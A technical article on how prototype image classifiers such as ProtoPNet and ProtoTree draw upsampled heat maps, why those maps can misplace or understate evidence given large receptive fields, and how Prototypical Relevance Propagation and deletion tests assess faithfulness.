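# Unfaithful upsampled heat maps and spatial misalignment in prototype networks

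## How a prototype network draws its heat map, and what the drawing assumes

A prototype network is an image classifier that labels an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. Its label for a photograph of a bird, for example, depends on how well parts of the photograph match the stored ones. The user sees each match as a patch of the new image beside a patch of a training image, with the explanation "this looks like that". Researchers in interpretable machine learning value the design because the classifier uses these comparisons to compute the label, whereas most other explanation methods are attempts to reconstruct what an already trained network did.

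The patches in those pairs come from a heat map, which colours the pixels of an image by their supposed importance to a score. The classifier works with a small grid of numbers and never uses the heat map, which a separate drawing routine makes from the grid for the user. In this literature, faithfulness is the degree to which a heat map marks the pixels that the score depends on. A network can therefore reason through prototypes as claimed and still have unfaithful heat maps, if the drawing routine colours the wrong pixels.

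### From image to similarity score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model from which most later prototype networks descend. Its first component is a backbone, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet photographs, which turns an image into a feature map. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the feature map is a 7 × 7 grid with one vector in each cell. Chen and colleagues used standard backbones from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families and added two small convolutional layers on top.

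A prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the cells. During training, the prototypes first move freely, and then a step called projection replaces each one with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class. After projection, every prototype is identical to the vector in one cell of a known photograph, which justifies showing that photograph as the network's basis for comparison.

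For a new image, the network measures the distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 cell vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. (The 2018 version of the paper has log(1 + 1/(d² + ε)), which only adds an extra ε to the numerator.) The similarity falls steeply as d² increases from zero, then flattens out. A perfect match has a similarity of log(1/ε), or about 9.2 if ε is 0.0001, but at d² = 1 the similarity is only about 0.69. The 49 values form the similarity map. The network keeps only the highest value, called the similarity score. A final layer multiplies the scores of all prototypes by learned weights and adds them up for each class.

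In an example from Chen and colleagues, a test image of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on one prototype of that class, which they identify as a head, and 4.392 on another, which they identify as a wing. If ε is negligible, those scores correspond to squared distances of roughly 0.0015 and 0.0125. The woodpecker class has the highest weighted sum of such scores. On cropped images from CUB-200-2011, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and it was more accurate with the two VGG backbones. The design seemed to add interpretability with little loss of accuracy, which partly explains how quickly others adopted it.

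This computation does not refer to any region of pixels. The maximum over the cells is the same wherever the best cell lies, and the final layer receives only that number, without the cell's location. Part names such as "head" and "wing" come only from looking at the heat map.

### From similarity map to highlighted box

The drawing in ProtoPNet proceeds as follows.

1. Take the full 7 × 7 similarity map for one prototype, from before the maximum.
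2. Enlarge it to 224 × 224 by interpolation, filling in smooth values between the grid's numbers. This is upsampling, and it makes no use of the backbone.
3. Find the 95th percentile of the enlarged map and keep the pixels at or above it.
4. Draw the smallest rectangle that encloses those pixels, and show its contents as the matching part.

The same routine draws the heat maps for the training photograph that supplied the prototype and for each test image, so any flaw in it affects both sides of the "this looks like that" comparison.

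The 95th percentile comes from the original paper. The paper's section on visualisation mentions only upsampling and leaves the details to a supplement. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) describes the interpolation as cubic, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) describes it as bicubic, which is the same thing on a two-dimensional grid.

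The percentile rule selects the top five per cent of pixels however well the prototype matches. In a 224 × 224 image, that is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a square some 50 pixels on a side. The size of the box therefore carries almost no information about the network. The box is larger than 50 × 50 only when the top values are scattered. For example, two separate peaks in the similarity map produce one rectangle that covers both peaks and everything between them, even though the classifier used only one of them.

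ProtoTree avoids that last problem. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, put the prototypes at the nodes of a decision tree. The similarity, exp(−d), lies between 0 and 1 and is used as the probability of sending the image down the right-hand branch. On CUB-200-2011, a tree with about 200 prototypes reached 82.2% accuracy, against 79.2% for a ProtoPNet with 2,000. To show where a prototype matches, Nauta and colleagues enlarge the similarity map by bicubic interpolation and draw a rectangle at the location of the best cell. According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, the procedure sets every other cell to zero before the enlargement. Interpolating a single non-zero cell always gives a blob of the same shape, apart from cropping at the edges, so the picture shows only the position of the best cell.

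Nauta and colleagues call the resulting tree a faithful explanation because it routes images with the exact vector found in the training photograph, not just a similar one. This guarantees the link between the prototype and a cell of the feature map, but not the link between that cell and the rectangle of pixels, and readers of the tree rely on both. Some ProtoTree prototypes landed on background, such as a green leaf that separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern. Nauta and colleagues interpreted these as biases that the tree had learned and made visible. They may be right, but their interpretation assumes that the cell encoded the leaf in the rectangle and not the bird next to it.

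### How much of the image reaches one cell

Both drawings assume that each cell of the feature map represents the square of the image directly beneath it. With a 7 × 7 grid over a 224 × 224 image, that square is 32 pixels wide and covers 2% of the image. But the cell's receptive field, the set of pixels that can affect its value, is much larger.

The size of the receptive field follows from the architecture. Each layer of a convolutional network computes a value from a small window of the layer below. Let k be the width of the window at layer l and s the stride, the number of positions the window moves between neighbouring outputs. Let j be the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells, and r the width of the receptive field. Starting from r₀ = 1 and j₀ = 1,

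r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1)

j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

The growth in the second line compounds because every pooling layer with stride 2 doubles j. Each later window then adds twice as many pixels to the receptive field as it would without that layer.

VGG19, one of ProtoPNet's original backbones, is a convenient example because only two kinds of layer matter here: convolutions with k = 3 and s = 1, and pooling layers with k = 2 and s = 2. It has five blocks, with 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 convolutions, and each block ends in a pooling layer. The values below are calculated from the recurrences.

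| After pooling layer | Distance between cells, j (pixels) | Receptive field, r (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 52 |
| 4 | 16 | 124 |
| 5 | 32 | 268 |

ProtoPNet's two extra layers have k = 1, so they leave r unchanged. The final receptive field is therefore 268 pixels wide, while the image is only 224. Part of each field falls outside the image and is clipped. The seven cells along one side have their centres at 16, 48, 80, 112, 144, 176 and 208 pixels, and each field extends 134 pixels to either side of its centre. After clipping, the widths are 150, 182, 214, 224, 214, 182 and 150 pixels, which average 188. The heights are clipped in the same way, so a field covers on average (188/224)², or about 70%, of the image. The share ranges from 45% for a corner cell to 100% for the middle cell.

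Carmichael and colleagues report the same 70% for VGG19, and 100% for most of the backbones in earlier work. They give VGG19 as the lowest, but by the arithmetic above VGG16, which Chen and colleagues also used, is lower, with a field of 212 pixels and a mean share of about 52%. ResNet34's field is 899 pixels wide, four times the width of the image, so every cell can depend on every pixel. Xu-Darme and colleagues note that ProtoPNet's published code computes the receptive field but never uses it.

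A reasonable defence of the drawing is that a cell's receptive field includes every pixel that *can* affect the cell, but most of them may hardly do so. The effective receptive field is the set of pixels that affect the cell appreciably. It is normally smaller and concentrated near the centre, because central pixels reach the cell by more routes. In one dimension, for example, two stacked convolutions of width 3 with equal weights have a receptive field five pixels wide, and the pixels contribute in the proportions 1 : 2 : 3 : 2 : 1. With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve whose width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers.

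A rough calculation for VGG19 suggests that a box of 50 × 50 pixels misses most of the influence on a cell, even when the box is perfectly centred. The calculation assumes that all the network's weights are equal, that pooling averages its inputs, and that nothing else in the network is non-linear. Under these assumptions, the influence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 31 pixels along each axis. About 95% of the influence along one axis lies within a strip 126 pixels wide, which is nearly four cells, and the box holds about a third of the total. A trained network will differ from this, perhaps a great deal and in either direction, because training decides which routes carry weight and the answer can vary from image to image. The effective receptive field therefore has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the recurrences or the upsampled map.

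### Wrong place, wrong extent, false resolution

Carmichael and colleagues point out that the original paper gives no justification for drawing the heat map this way. They suppose the intuition is that the feature map corresponds spatially to the image. Chen and colleagues come close to stating this when they write that the similarity map "preserves the spatial relation of the convolutional output". That is true, but it doesn't establish that positions in the convolutional output correspond to the same positions in the image. The drawing can go wrong at that step in three distinct ways, and fixing one may not fix the others.

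The heat map can highlight the wrong place. Carmichael and colleagues offer a thought experiment in which a step added after the backbone transposes the feature map, so that rows become columns. Every similarity score stays the same, because the maximum does not depend on position, and so does every classification. The heat map, however, now highlights a different place. Any fixed reshuffling of the 49 cells would have the same effect. The correct place for the colour depends on the architecture, which the drawing routine does not take into account, and cannot be worked out from the scores alone.

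Real backbones contain no such shuffle, and in VGG19 the centre of each unclipped field coincides with the centre of the nominal square. Smaller displacements are still common. In the standard ResNets, which pad odd-sized windows evenly, the field of the first cell is centred on the very edge of the image, while an even division of the image places that cell about 16 pixels further in. Every cell is shifted by the same amount, half a cell down and half a cell to the right. Clipping adds another displacement near the borders. The field of a corner cell in VGG19 runs from the edge to pixel 150 along each axis, so its middle is at 75, but the drawing puts the cell at 16. A larger error arises when the network has learned to use something off-centre within the field, such as the bird beside the leaf, and this error cannot be detected from the geometry.

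Even a box in the right place may be far too small, if the score also depends on pixels well outside it. This dependence is called spatial misalignment. In VGG19, an average of 70% of the image could affect a score that the user sees attached to a box covering about 5%. Carmichael and colleagues ask whether it is fair, then, to tell a user that only about 5% of the input contributed. For the reasons just given, the receptive field alone does not prove that the pixels outside the box matter. But the architecture does not justify the box either, so someone would have to test whether those pixels affect the score.

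The error of false resolution comes from interpolation. The similarity map has 49 numbers and the picture has 50,176 pixels, about a thousand for each number. Bicubic interpolation computes each pixel as a weighted mix of the sixteen nearest cells, which produces smooth contours that seem to follow a beak or a wing bar but add no information to the 49 numbers. Because some of the weights are negative, the enlarged map can exceed the highest value the network computed. Carmichael and colleagues worry that non-experts will take such a map for a pixel-by-pixel estimate of importance, and they probably have no way to tell that it isn't. A plain mosaic of 49 squares would make the true resolution obvious, though it would have the same errors of place and extent.

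A separate complaint about prototype networks is that two patches which are close in the feature space may not look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues discussed this in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). A perfect heat map would show exactly which pixels the network had matched, but the match might still seem baffling. Nauta and colleagues had this problem with ProtoTree, as they could not always tell why the model rated an image as highly similar to a prototype.

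### How far the practice spread, and whether it persists

Much of the spread came through shared software. Xu-Darme and colleagues say that ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet inherited ProtoPNet's code base. These models change how classes share prototypes, the shape of a prototype, or the geometry of the space in which the comparison takes place. Xu-Darme and colleagues did not test them and claim only that they could in theory have the same fault. They did test ProtoPNet and ProtoTree by deleting pixels, and found that the displayed patches were less faithful than patches derived from the network's gradients. According to Carmichael and colleagues, the great majority of papers on ProtoPNet's successors do not discuss the step from feature map to pixels.

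The 2023 criticism has not changed how every paper describes the heat map. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) still describes the enlarged similarity map as a heat map of the part of the image that most resembles the prototype. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field's open problems, introduces ProtoPNet by saying that locations in the feature grid "can be mapped back to pixel regions". This is strictly true, since each location has a receptive field, and it is harmless enough in a background section, but a newcomer will picture each region as a small square.

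Two papers from 2026 make the stronger claim that the best cell locates the evidence. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned prototypes with fixed directions in the feature space, several for each class. At every cell, the network applies a softmax across the channels of the feature map, so a cell that responds strongly in one channel must respond weakly in the others. The network then takes the maximum of each channel over all cells. To draw the explanation, *OPAL* linearly rescales the coordinates of the cell with the maximum to the size of the image and shows the patch found there, which it calls the "exact evidence" behind the channel's contribution.

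This is an improvement in one respect, because no similarity map gets enlarged and so there are no invented contours and no false resolution. But the linear rescaling still makes the old assumption about place and extent, in its simplest form. Each channel's maximum comes from a single cell, but not necessarily from a single patch of the image. Carretero and colleagues used ResNet, EfficientNet-V2 and ConvNeXt backbones on images of 224 × 224 pixels, with ConvNeXt-Tiny as the main one. The standard ConvNeXt-Tiny has eighteen blocks with windows 7 pixels wide, and the recurrences give a receptive field of 1,688 pixels, more than seven times the width of the image. The softmax does not narrow this, because it acts within each cell and not between cells. In their limitations, Carretero and colleagues say that the locality of convolutional backbones "naturally" grounds the evidence in the image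 plane. This states the 2018 assumption explicitly, but it applies less well to ConvNeXt-Tiny than to VGG19.

The other paper, *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), by Jia, Wang and colleagues, addresses the tendency of a class's prototypes to converge on the same feature. It forces the prototypes to stay at right angles to one another, which confines them to a Stiefel manifold, the set of all such arrangements of vectors. In describing how prototype networks work in general, Jia and colleagues write that the coordinate of the best cell "precisely localizes the semantic part in the input". To explain their own model, they compute a heat map over the cells and take its maximum as the region that contributed most. They do not give a rule for enlarging the map.

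How much of the image a cell can draw on depends on the backbone. Jia and colleagues used images of 448 × 448 pixels, twice the usual width, so the 212-pixel field of VGG16 covers at most 22% of the image. That is meaningfully local, though still about forty times the area of the 32-pixel square that belongs to one cell. In ResNet34, which they also used, every cell can draw on the whole image even at this size. Jia and colleagues report a better deletion score (DAUC) than ProtoPNet's on CUB-200-2011 (3.45 against 6.20, where lower is better) and take it as a sign of causal faithfulness. The better score suggests that their heat map ranks regions more sensibly than its rivals do, but it doesn't support the claim "precisely localizes", because it puts no limit on how far the evidence extends beyond the best cell.

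## Prototypical Relevance Propagation: tracing the similarity score back to pixels

In *This looks more like that* (2021), Gautam, Höhne and colleagues published an early criticism of the upsampled heat map and proposed a replacement. They called the map coarse, because it is upsampled from a small grid, and spatially imprecise, because it ignores the effective receptive field.

The paper's first example is a photograph of a horse on grass, with a watermark in the lower left corner. The upsampled map for one prototype of the class "horse" highlighted that corner, which contains both grass and text, so a user could see that something there mattered but not whether it was the grass or the text. Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) replaces the upsampled map by propagating the similarity score backwards through the backbone to the pixels. On the same photograph, PRP highlighted parts of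 the text.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

PRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for explaining ordinary image classifiers. LRP treats a network's output, such as its score for "horse", as a quantity of relevance to distribute. Starting at the top layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The heat map shows how much relevance each pixel receives.

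Let x_i be the activation of neuron i and w_ij the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. The contribution of i to j is z_ij = x_i · w_ij, and the simplest rule is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) explains that a neuron therefore receives more relevance if it is more active or has stronger connections. The shares that leave each neuron j add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance, and the pixels' relevance adds up to the original score. This property is called conservation. Programs usually add a small ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes conservation approximate.

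The simple rule behaves badly when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because the denominator is then tiny and the shares are huge. The alpha-beta rule avoids this by dividing up the two kinds of contribution separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj + β · z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj) · R_j

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of z. The total relevance stays the same if α + β = 1. Other papers, such as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), write this condition as α − β = 1 because they give β the opposite sign. Gautam and colleagues chose α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions.

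### The rules of PRP

PRP applies the following rules in order, starting from the similarity score s of one prototype.

1. The relevance is s. All of it goes to the cell with the highest similarity, and the other 48 cells get nothing.
2. The cell's relevance is split among its channels, of which this network has 128. If d_c is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype in channel c, then γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε), and channel c receives R_c = s · γ_c / (Σ_k γ_k + ε), with ε = 0.0001.
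3. The alpha-beta rule, with α = 1 and β = 0, carries the relevance down through the convolutions.
4. A separate rule carries it from the first layer to the pixels.

The last rule is necessary because pixel values can be negative once a program has normalised the image, whereas the activations inside these networks are mostly zero or above. It comes from *deep Taylor decomposition*, a mathematical account of LRP that *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) set out. With l_i and h_i as the lowest and highest values a pixel can take,

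R_i = Σ_j [(z_ij − l_i · w⁺_ij − h_i · w⁻_ij) / Σ_k (z_kj − l_k · w⁺_kj − h_k · w⁻_kj)] · R_j

The numerator is (x_i − l_i) · w_ij for a positive weight and (x_i − h_i) · w_ij for a negative weight, and it is never below zero. A pixel therefore receives more relevance the further its value is from the one that would have contributed least to the neuron's activation.

Using different rules for different layers is called the composite rule. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of explanation methods in geoscience, describes it as a way to combine the strengths of several rules and notes that specialists recommended it in 2020 as best practice for deep convolutional networks.

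Suppose, for example, that the best cell has only two channels, A and B, and that its squared differences from the prototype are 0.00266 in A and 0.00404 in B. The total squared distance is 0.0067, which gives a similarity score of 5.00. γ is about 362 for A and 242 for B, so A receives 3 units of relevance and B receives 2. Below them are three neurons with activations 1, 2 and 1. Their weights are 2, 0.5 and −1 to A, and −1, 0.5 and 3 to B.

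| Neuron | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance with α = 1, β = 0 | Relevance with the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 − 0.67 = 2.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.67 = 2.17 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | −1.5 + 2 = 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Both rules conserve the score of 5, but PRP's rule gives neuron 3 as much relevance as neuron 2, while the simple rule gives it less than a quarter as much. Conservation therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and any LRP heat map depends partly on the choice of rule.

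The split among channels in step 2 is also a convention. No way of dividing the similarity score is uniquely correct, because the score is a logarithm of the total distance rather than a sum of per-channel amounts. PRP's formula gives the largest shares to the channels where the cell and prototype agree best, even if both values are close to zero. This agreement raises the similarity score, but it may not correspond to anything a user could see in the image.

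An upsampled map blends all 49 similarities, while PRP traces only the highest one back to the pixels. A PRP map can still colour several separate places, because a single cell may draw on all of them. PRP is slower, though this hardly matters for inspecting a trained network. In the journal version, *This looks More Like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), a PRP map took 0.71 seconds on average and an upsampled map 0.001 seconds.

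### A yellow square on the stop signs

Gautam and colleagues wanted to know whether heat maps could reveal a "Clever Hans" artefact, an irrelevant mark that a network learns because it happens to accompany a class in the training images. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. If some prototypes in a prototype network have learned such a mark, a user should be able to fix the problem easily by spotting those prototypes in the heat maps and deleting them.

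To test this, the researchers used LISA, a set of video frames of American traffic signs filmed from a car, with the signs grouped into five classes. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to the bottom of stop signs. In three versions of the training set, the square appeared on all the stop signs (CH-100), half of them (CH-50) or a fifth of them (CH-20). A fourth version (BD-15) imitated a *backdoor*, a deliberate attack on the training data, in which 15% of the stop signs had the square and were mislabeled "speed limit". Each network had a ResNet34 backbone and ten prototypes per class.

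The researchers then deleted the prototypes whose upsampled maps seemed to point to the square and retrained the final layer to reweight the remaining prototypes. The table gives the percentage of stop signs that each network classified correctly.

| Training set | Test images | Original network | Suspect prototypes deleted | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-100 | with square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
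| CH-100 | without square | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| CH-50 | with square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CH-50 | without square | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| BD-15 | with square | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| BD-15 | without square | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

The CH-100 network had learned the square, since it recognised almost no stop signs without it. None of its ten upsampled maps clearly marked the square, but two seemed to touch it. Deleting those two prototypes seemed partly successful before the final layer was retrained. After retraining, the network used the remaining eight prototypes to recognise 88.8% of stop signs with the square and only 38.2% without it. Those eight must also have carried information about the square, although their heat maps did not show this.

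This is the best evidence in the paper that upsampling can hide a real bias, because it comes from the network's accuracy after the suspect prototypes were removed and doesn't rely on PRP. The backdoor result supports it. Only one speed-limit prototype looked suspect in the upsampled maps, but deleting it and retraining left 97.5% of the marked stop signs misclassified.

The CH-50 result is weaker than Gautam and colleagues suggest. They note that deleting two suspects did not reduce accuracy on signs with the square, but a network free of the bias might also recognise those signs. The accuracy gap between signs with and without the square is more informative. It was 5.4 percentage points before the repair and 5.5 after, so the repair did not narrow it, though there was little bias to remove.

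For a test image with the square, the CH-50 network's upsampled maps coloured broad areas near the square, while the PRP maps for all ten prototypes coloured the square itself, seven strongly and three weakly. One of the PRP maps also highlighted the letters "ST". In the backdoor network, PRP coloured the square for almost every speed-limit prototype. Gautam and colleagues concluded that the artefact was entangled with the whole set of prototypes, which would explain why deleting one or two had failed.

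### Measuring the difference

The examples with coloured squares are persuasive but don't prove that the heat maps highlight the right pixels, so Gautam and colleagues also ran a *relevance ordering test*. They copied pixels from a real stop sign into an image of random noise, starting with those that the heat map ranked highest. If the map is faithful, the similarity score should rise quickly. Across 50 stop signs, with and without the square, the average score rose more steeply for PRP than for upsampling. The 2021 version repeated the test with the score for the class "stop sign", and PRP again did better.

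In the test, two of the ten prototypes in the CH-50 network, numbers 6 and 8, had high similarity scores even for pure noise, and Gautam and colleagues concluded that these two had learned nothing specific. They are also two of the three prototypes whose PRP maps coloured the square weakly. If a prototype responds to noise about as well as to a stop sign, the colour on the square can hardly explain its score, a difficulty the researchers did not pursue. PRP may sometimes colour a feature merely because it is conspicuous.

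Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2022) later studied a bias that arises in medical data, rather than planted squares, in *Demonstrating The Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-based Diagnostics*. They combined X-rays from two hospital systems and varied how many of the pneumonia cases came from each. When all the pneumonia cases came from one system and all the other images from the second, the network learned to identify the hospital, so it was almost always right on test images arranged the same way and almost always wrong when the arrangement was reversed. With balanced sources, its accuracy on a balanced test set was only 63.89%, which shows how hard it was to detect pneumonia itself.

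The accuracies alone show this bias, but they don't show which part of the X-ray identifies the hospital. PRP maps highlighted the text that hospitals print on their images, as well as chest tubes and drips. The maps for the balanced network still highlighted some of these medical objects. The upsampled maps of the same prototypes were too vague to show which parts of the image were responsible.

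The researchers replaced the half of the pixels that each map ranked lowest with random values, then measured the average drop in the similarity score. A smaller drop is better because it means the map ranked the pixels that mattered in the top half.

| Source of the pneumonia cases in training | Fall with upsampling (%) | Fall with PRP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All from the second system | 13.07 | 9.70 |
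| Half from each | 52.58 | 48.37 |
| All from the first system | 12.47 | 12.92 |

PRP did better than upsampling in two of the three networks and slightly worse in the third. It also did better in all three on a related measure, the share of cases in which the score rose after the replacement, by 2 to 5 percentage points. These gains are modest and come from one trained network in each condition. On this evidence, PRP is somewhat more faithful than upsampling, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the pictures. Xu-Darme and colleagues, who deleted the highest-ranked pixels instead, also found PRP more faithful.

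### Cleaning the data instead of the network

Since nearly every prototype had picked up the square, Gautam and colleagues gave up on deleting prototypes and tried to remove the marked images from the training set. Each image has ten PRP maps for its class, one per prototype. They treated these maps as different views of the image and sorted the images into two clusters with *multi-view clustering*, which groups items by combining several descriptions of each. If the method works, one cluster holds the marked images.

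The most reliable algorithm, Co-Reg, sorted 99.57% of images correctly for CH-50, 94.54% for CH-20 and 99.42% for the backdoor set. CoMVC, a neural clustering method, was almost perfect on CH-50 but averaged 82.27% on CH-20, with a standard deviation of 20.52 points between runs. Putting every CH-20 image into one cluster would score about 80%. SpRAy, an older technique designed to cluster one LRP map per image, scored 54.06% on CH-50, barely better than chance.

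The clustering algorithm accounts for part of this success. SpRAy did no better on CH-50 when the researchers gave it all ten PRP maps joined together (53.52%), so good maps alone were not enough. The researchers did not cluster the upsampled maps for comparison, so it is unclear how much PRP contributed. They measured how well the images were sorted, but did not report the accuracy of a network retrained on the cleaned images. In the journal version, they acknowledge that a person still has to inspect the clusters to interpret them, and that the method needs testing with several artefacts in one class.

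### Whether the map depends on the prototype

The most serious objection to PRP predates it and concerns the rule it uses in the convolutions, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that this rule tends to lose information about a network's later layers, including those that decide the class. On a VGG-16 network, the rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Replacing the later layers' weights with random numbers also hardly changed the maps.

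This happens because, without negative contributions, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to turn every starting vector toward the same direction. Suppose each of two neurons passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the other. Relevance of (1, 0) becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one layer and about (0.505, 0.495) after five. Relevance of (0, 1) becomes about (0.495, 0.505) after five layers, so the map then contains very little information about where the relevance began.

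PRP starts from the winning cell and the division of relevance among its channels. Information about the cell's location should survive propagation better than information about the channels, because convolutions mix neighbouring positions gradually. However, Sixt and colleagues also found considerable convergence across positions when they applied the composite rule to ResNet-50. If something similar happens in ResNet34, which they didn't test, two prototypes that match the same cell for different reasons could have nearly the same PRP map. That map would mark whatever stands out around the cell, such as a yellow square. This would explain prototypes 6 and 8, though nobody has shown that it does.

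Gautam and colleagues cite this work in passing but don't respond to it. Some of their results count against the worst case, since different prototypes for "horse" produced maps centred on the horse, the rider, the grass and the watermark. But these prototypes may have matched different cells. A better test would keep the cell fixed, substitute another prototype, and see whether the map changed. They report neither this test nor one with randomised weights.

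PRP's good results in the relevance ordering test don't refute the objection either. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of why maps of this family can do well in tests that cover up parts of an image, yet barely change when the weights are randomised. A map that marks the whole stop sign would help almost any stop-sign prototype recover its score, so it could pass the test without showing what distinguishes one prototype from another.

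Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) independently tested their own version of PRP on a ProtoPNet trained on the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. For the western grebe, PRP marked the edges of the upper body, where the upsampled map had covered the body or tail imprecisely. For the red-breasted merganser, it marked the beak, although the prototype appeared to show the back of the head. In most images PRP favoured nearby edges. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found the PRP maps more precise but not conclusively easier to interpret.

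The merganser case is harder to judge than they imply. They identified the prototype as the back of the head from ProtoPNet's own picture of it, which comes from upsampling, so the prototype may have encoded the beak all along. The preference for edges is more troubling because we would expect it if the maps no longer reflected the prototype. But it would also appear if the network really relied on edges.

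### An explanation added afterwards

PRP also weakens one argument for prototype networks, that they need no separate explanation method. In the X-ray study, Gautam and colleagues describe their approach as self-explaining and not reliant on explanations added after training. The prototypes fit that description, but PRP doesn't, because it is a version of LRP applied to a trained network. Upsampling is also an added step, and a cruder one, so PRP makes the network no less transparent than before. However, its users have to trust a set of propagation rules as well as the prototypes.

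Those rules don't change the network, so a prototype that depends on pixels far from its apparent match will still depend on them, even if PRP shows this clearly. PRP can, however, make a misleading picture less likely. Gautam and colleagues showed upsampling hiding a bias that the network had, while Xu-Darme and colleagues found cases of the reverse, in which upsampled patches lay on the background and PRP marked the bird.

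## Deletion tests of the patches shown by ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

Most of the evidence for PRP so far comes from the group that designed it. A separate group, Xu-Darme and colleagues, compared PRP with upsampling and with a simpler gradient-based method on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They asked whether the displayed patches contain the pixels that a similarity score depends on, and whether the many patches that seem to show background mean that the networks rely on background.

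They trained five networks for this. Two were ProtoPNets trained on CUB-200-2011 images cropped to the bird, one with a VGG19 backbone and one with ResNet50. A third ProtoPNet, with ResNet50, was trained on Stanford Cars, a set of 16,185 photographs of 196 car models. The other two were ProtoTrees with ResNet50, one trained on Stanford Cars and one on uncropped CUB-200-2011 images. The ProtoPNets were 71% to 75% accurate and the ProtoTrees about 83%.

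### SmoothGrads times input

The gradient of a similarity score at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Maps of raw gradients look speckled, because the gradient can differ sharply between two almost identical images. SmoothGrads reduces the speckle by adding random noise to several copies of the image and averaging their gradients. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies, with noise whose standard deviation was a fifth of the image's range of values.

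They then multiplied each averaged gradient by the pixel's own value. The reason for this step is clearest in a simple kind of network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider networks whose neurons pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU networks). If such a network f has no bias terms, multiplying the whole image x by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to k, and then setting k to 1, gives

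f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

The products of gradient and pixel value therefore add up to the output, as relevance does in LRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier proofs that several well-known methods, including one version of LRP, are equivalent to this product in ReLU networks, so SmoothGrads times input can represent these methods.

The sum is not exact in a prototype network because real backbones have bias terms and the final similarity formula is not linear. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the implicit bias terms from batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside many networks, are often much larger than the explicit ones.

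The noise also solves a problem that Xu-Darme and colleagues do not discuss. When ProtoPNet compares a prototype with the photograph it came from, the match is perfect, so the similarity is at its maximum. Every gradient is zero at a smooth maximum, so a plain gradient map would be blank. The noisy copies are slightly off the maximum and have nonzero gradients to average.

Xu-Darme and colleagues averaged both the SmoothGrads and PRP maps over the three colour channels, took absolute values and blurred the result with a filter five pixels wide. PRP took about 1.4 times as long to compute as SmoothGrads.

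### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

The deletion test works as follows for one image, one prototype and one kind of heat map.

1. Find the cell of the feature map with the highest similarity to the prototype, and record that similarity.
2. Rank the pixels of the image by their value in the heat map.
3. Colour the top 0.1% of pixels black, run the image through the network again, and record the new similarity at the same cell.
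4. Divide the new similarity by the old one.
5. Repeat with the top 0.2%, 0.3% and so on, up to 2%.

If the heat map is faithful, the ratio should fall quickly. The area under the deletion curve (AUDC) summarises the fall in one number, and lower is better. The largest possible area is 0.02, which is a ratio of 1 over a range of 0.02. Xu-Darme and colleagues multiplied their areas by 10,000, so their maximum is 200. Dividing a reported AUDC by 200 gives the share of the similarity that remains, averaged over all the deletions.

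Using the same cell in step 3 keeps the loss visible even if another cell becomes the maximum. It also means that the AUDC does not measure the effect on the classification, because the network would use that other cell to classify the image.

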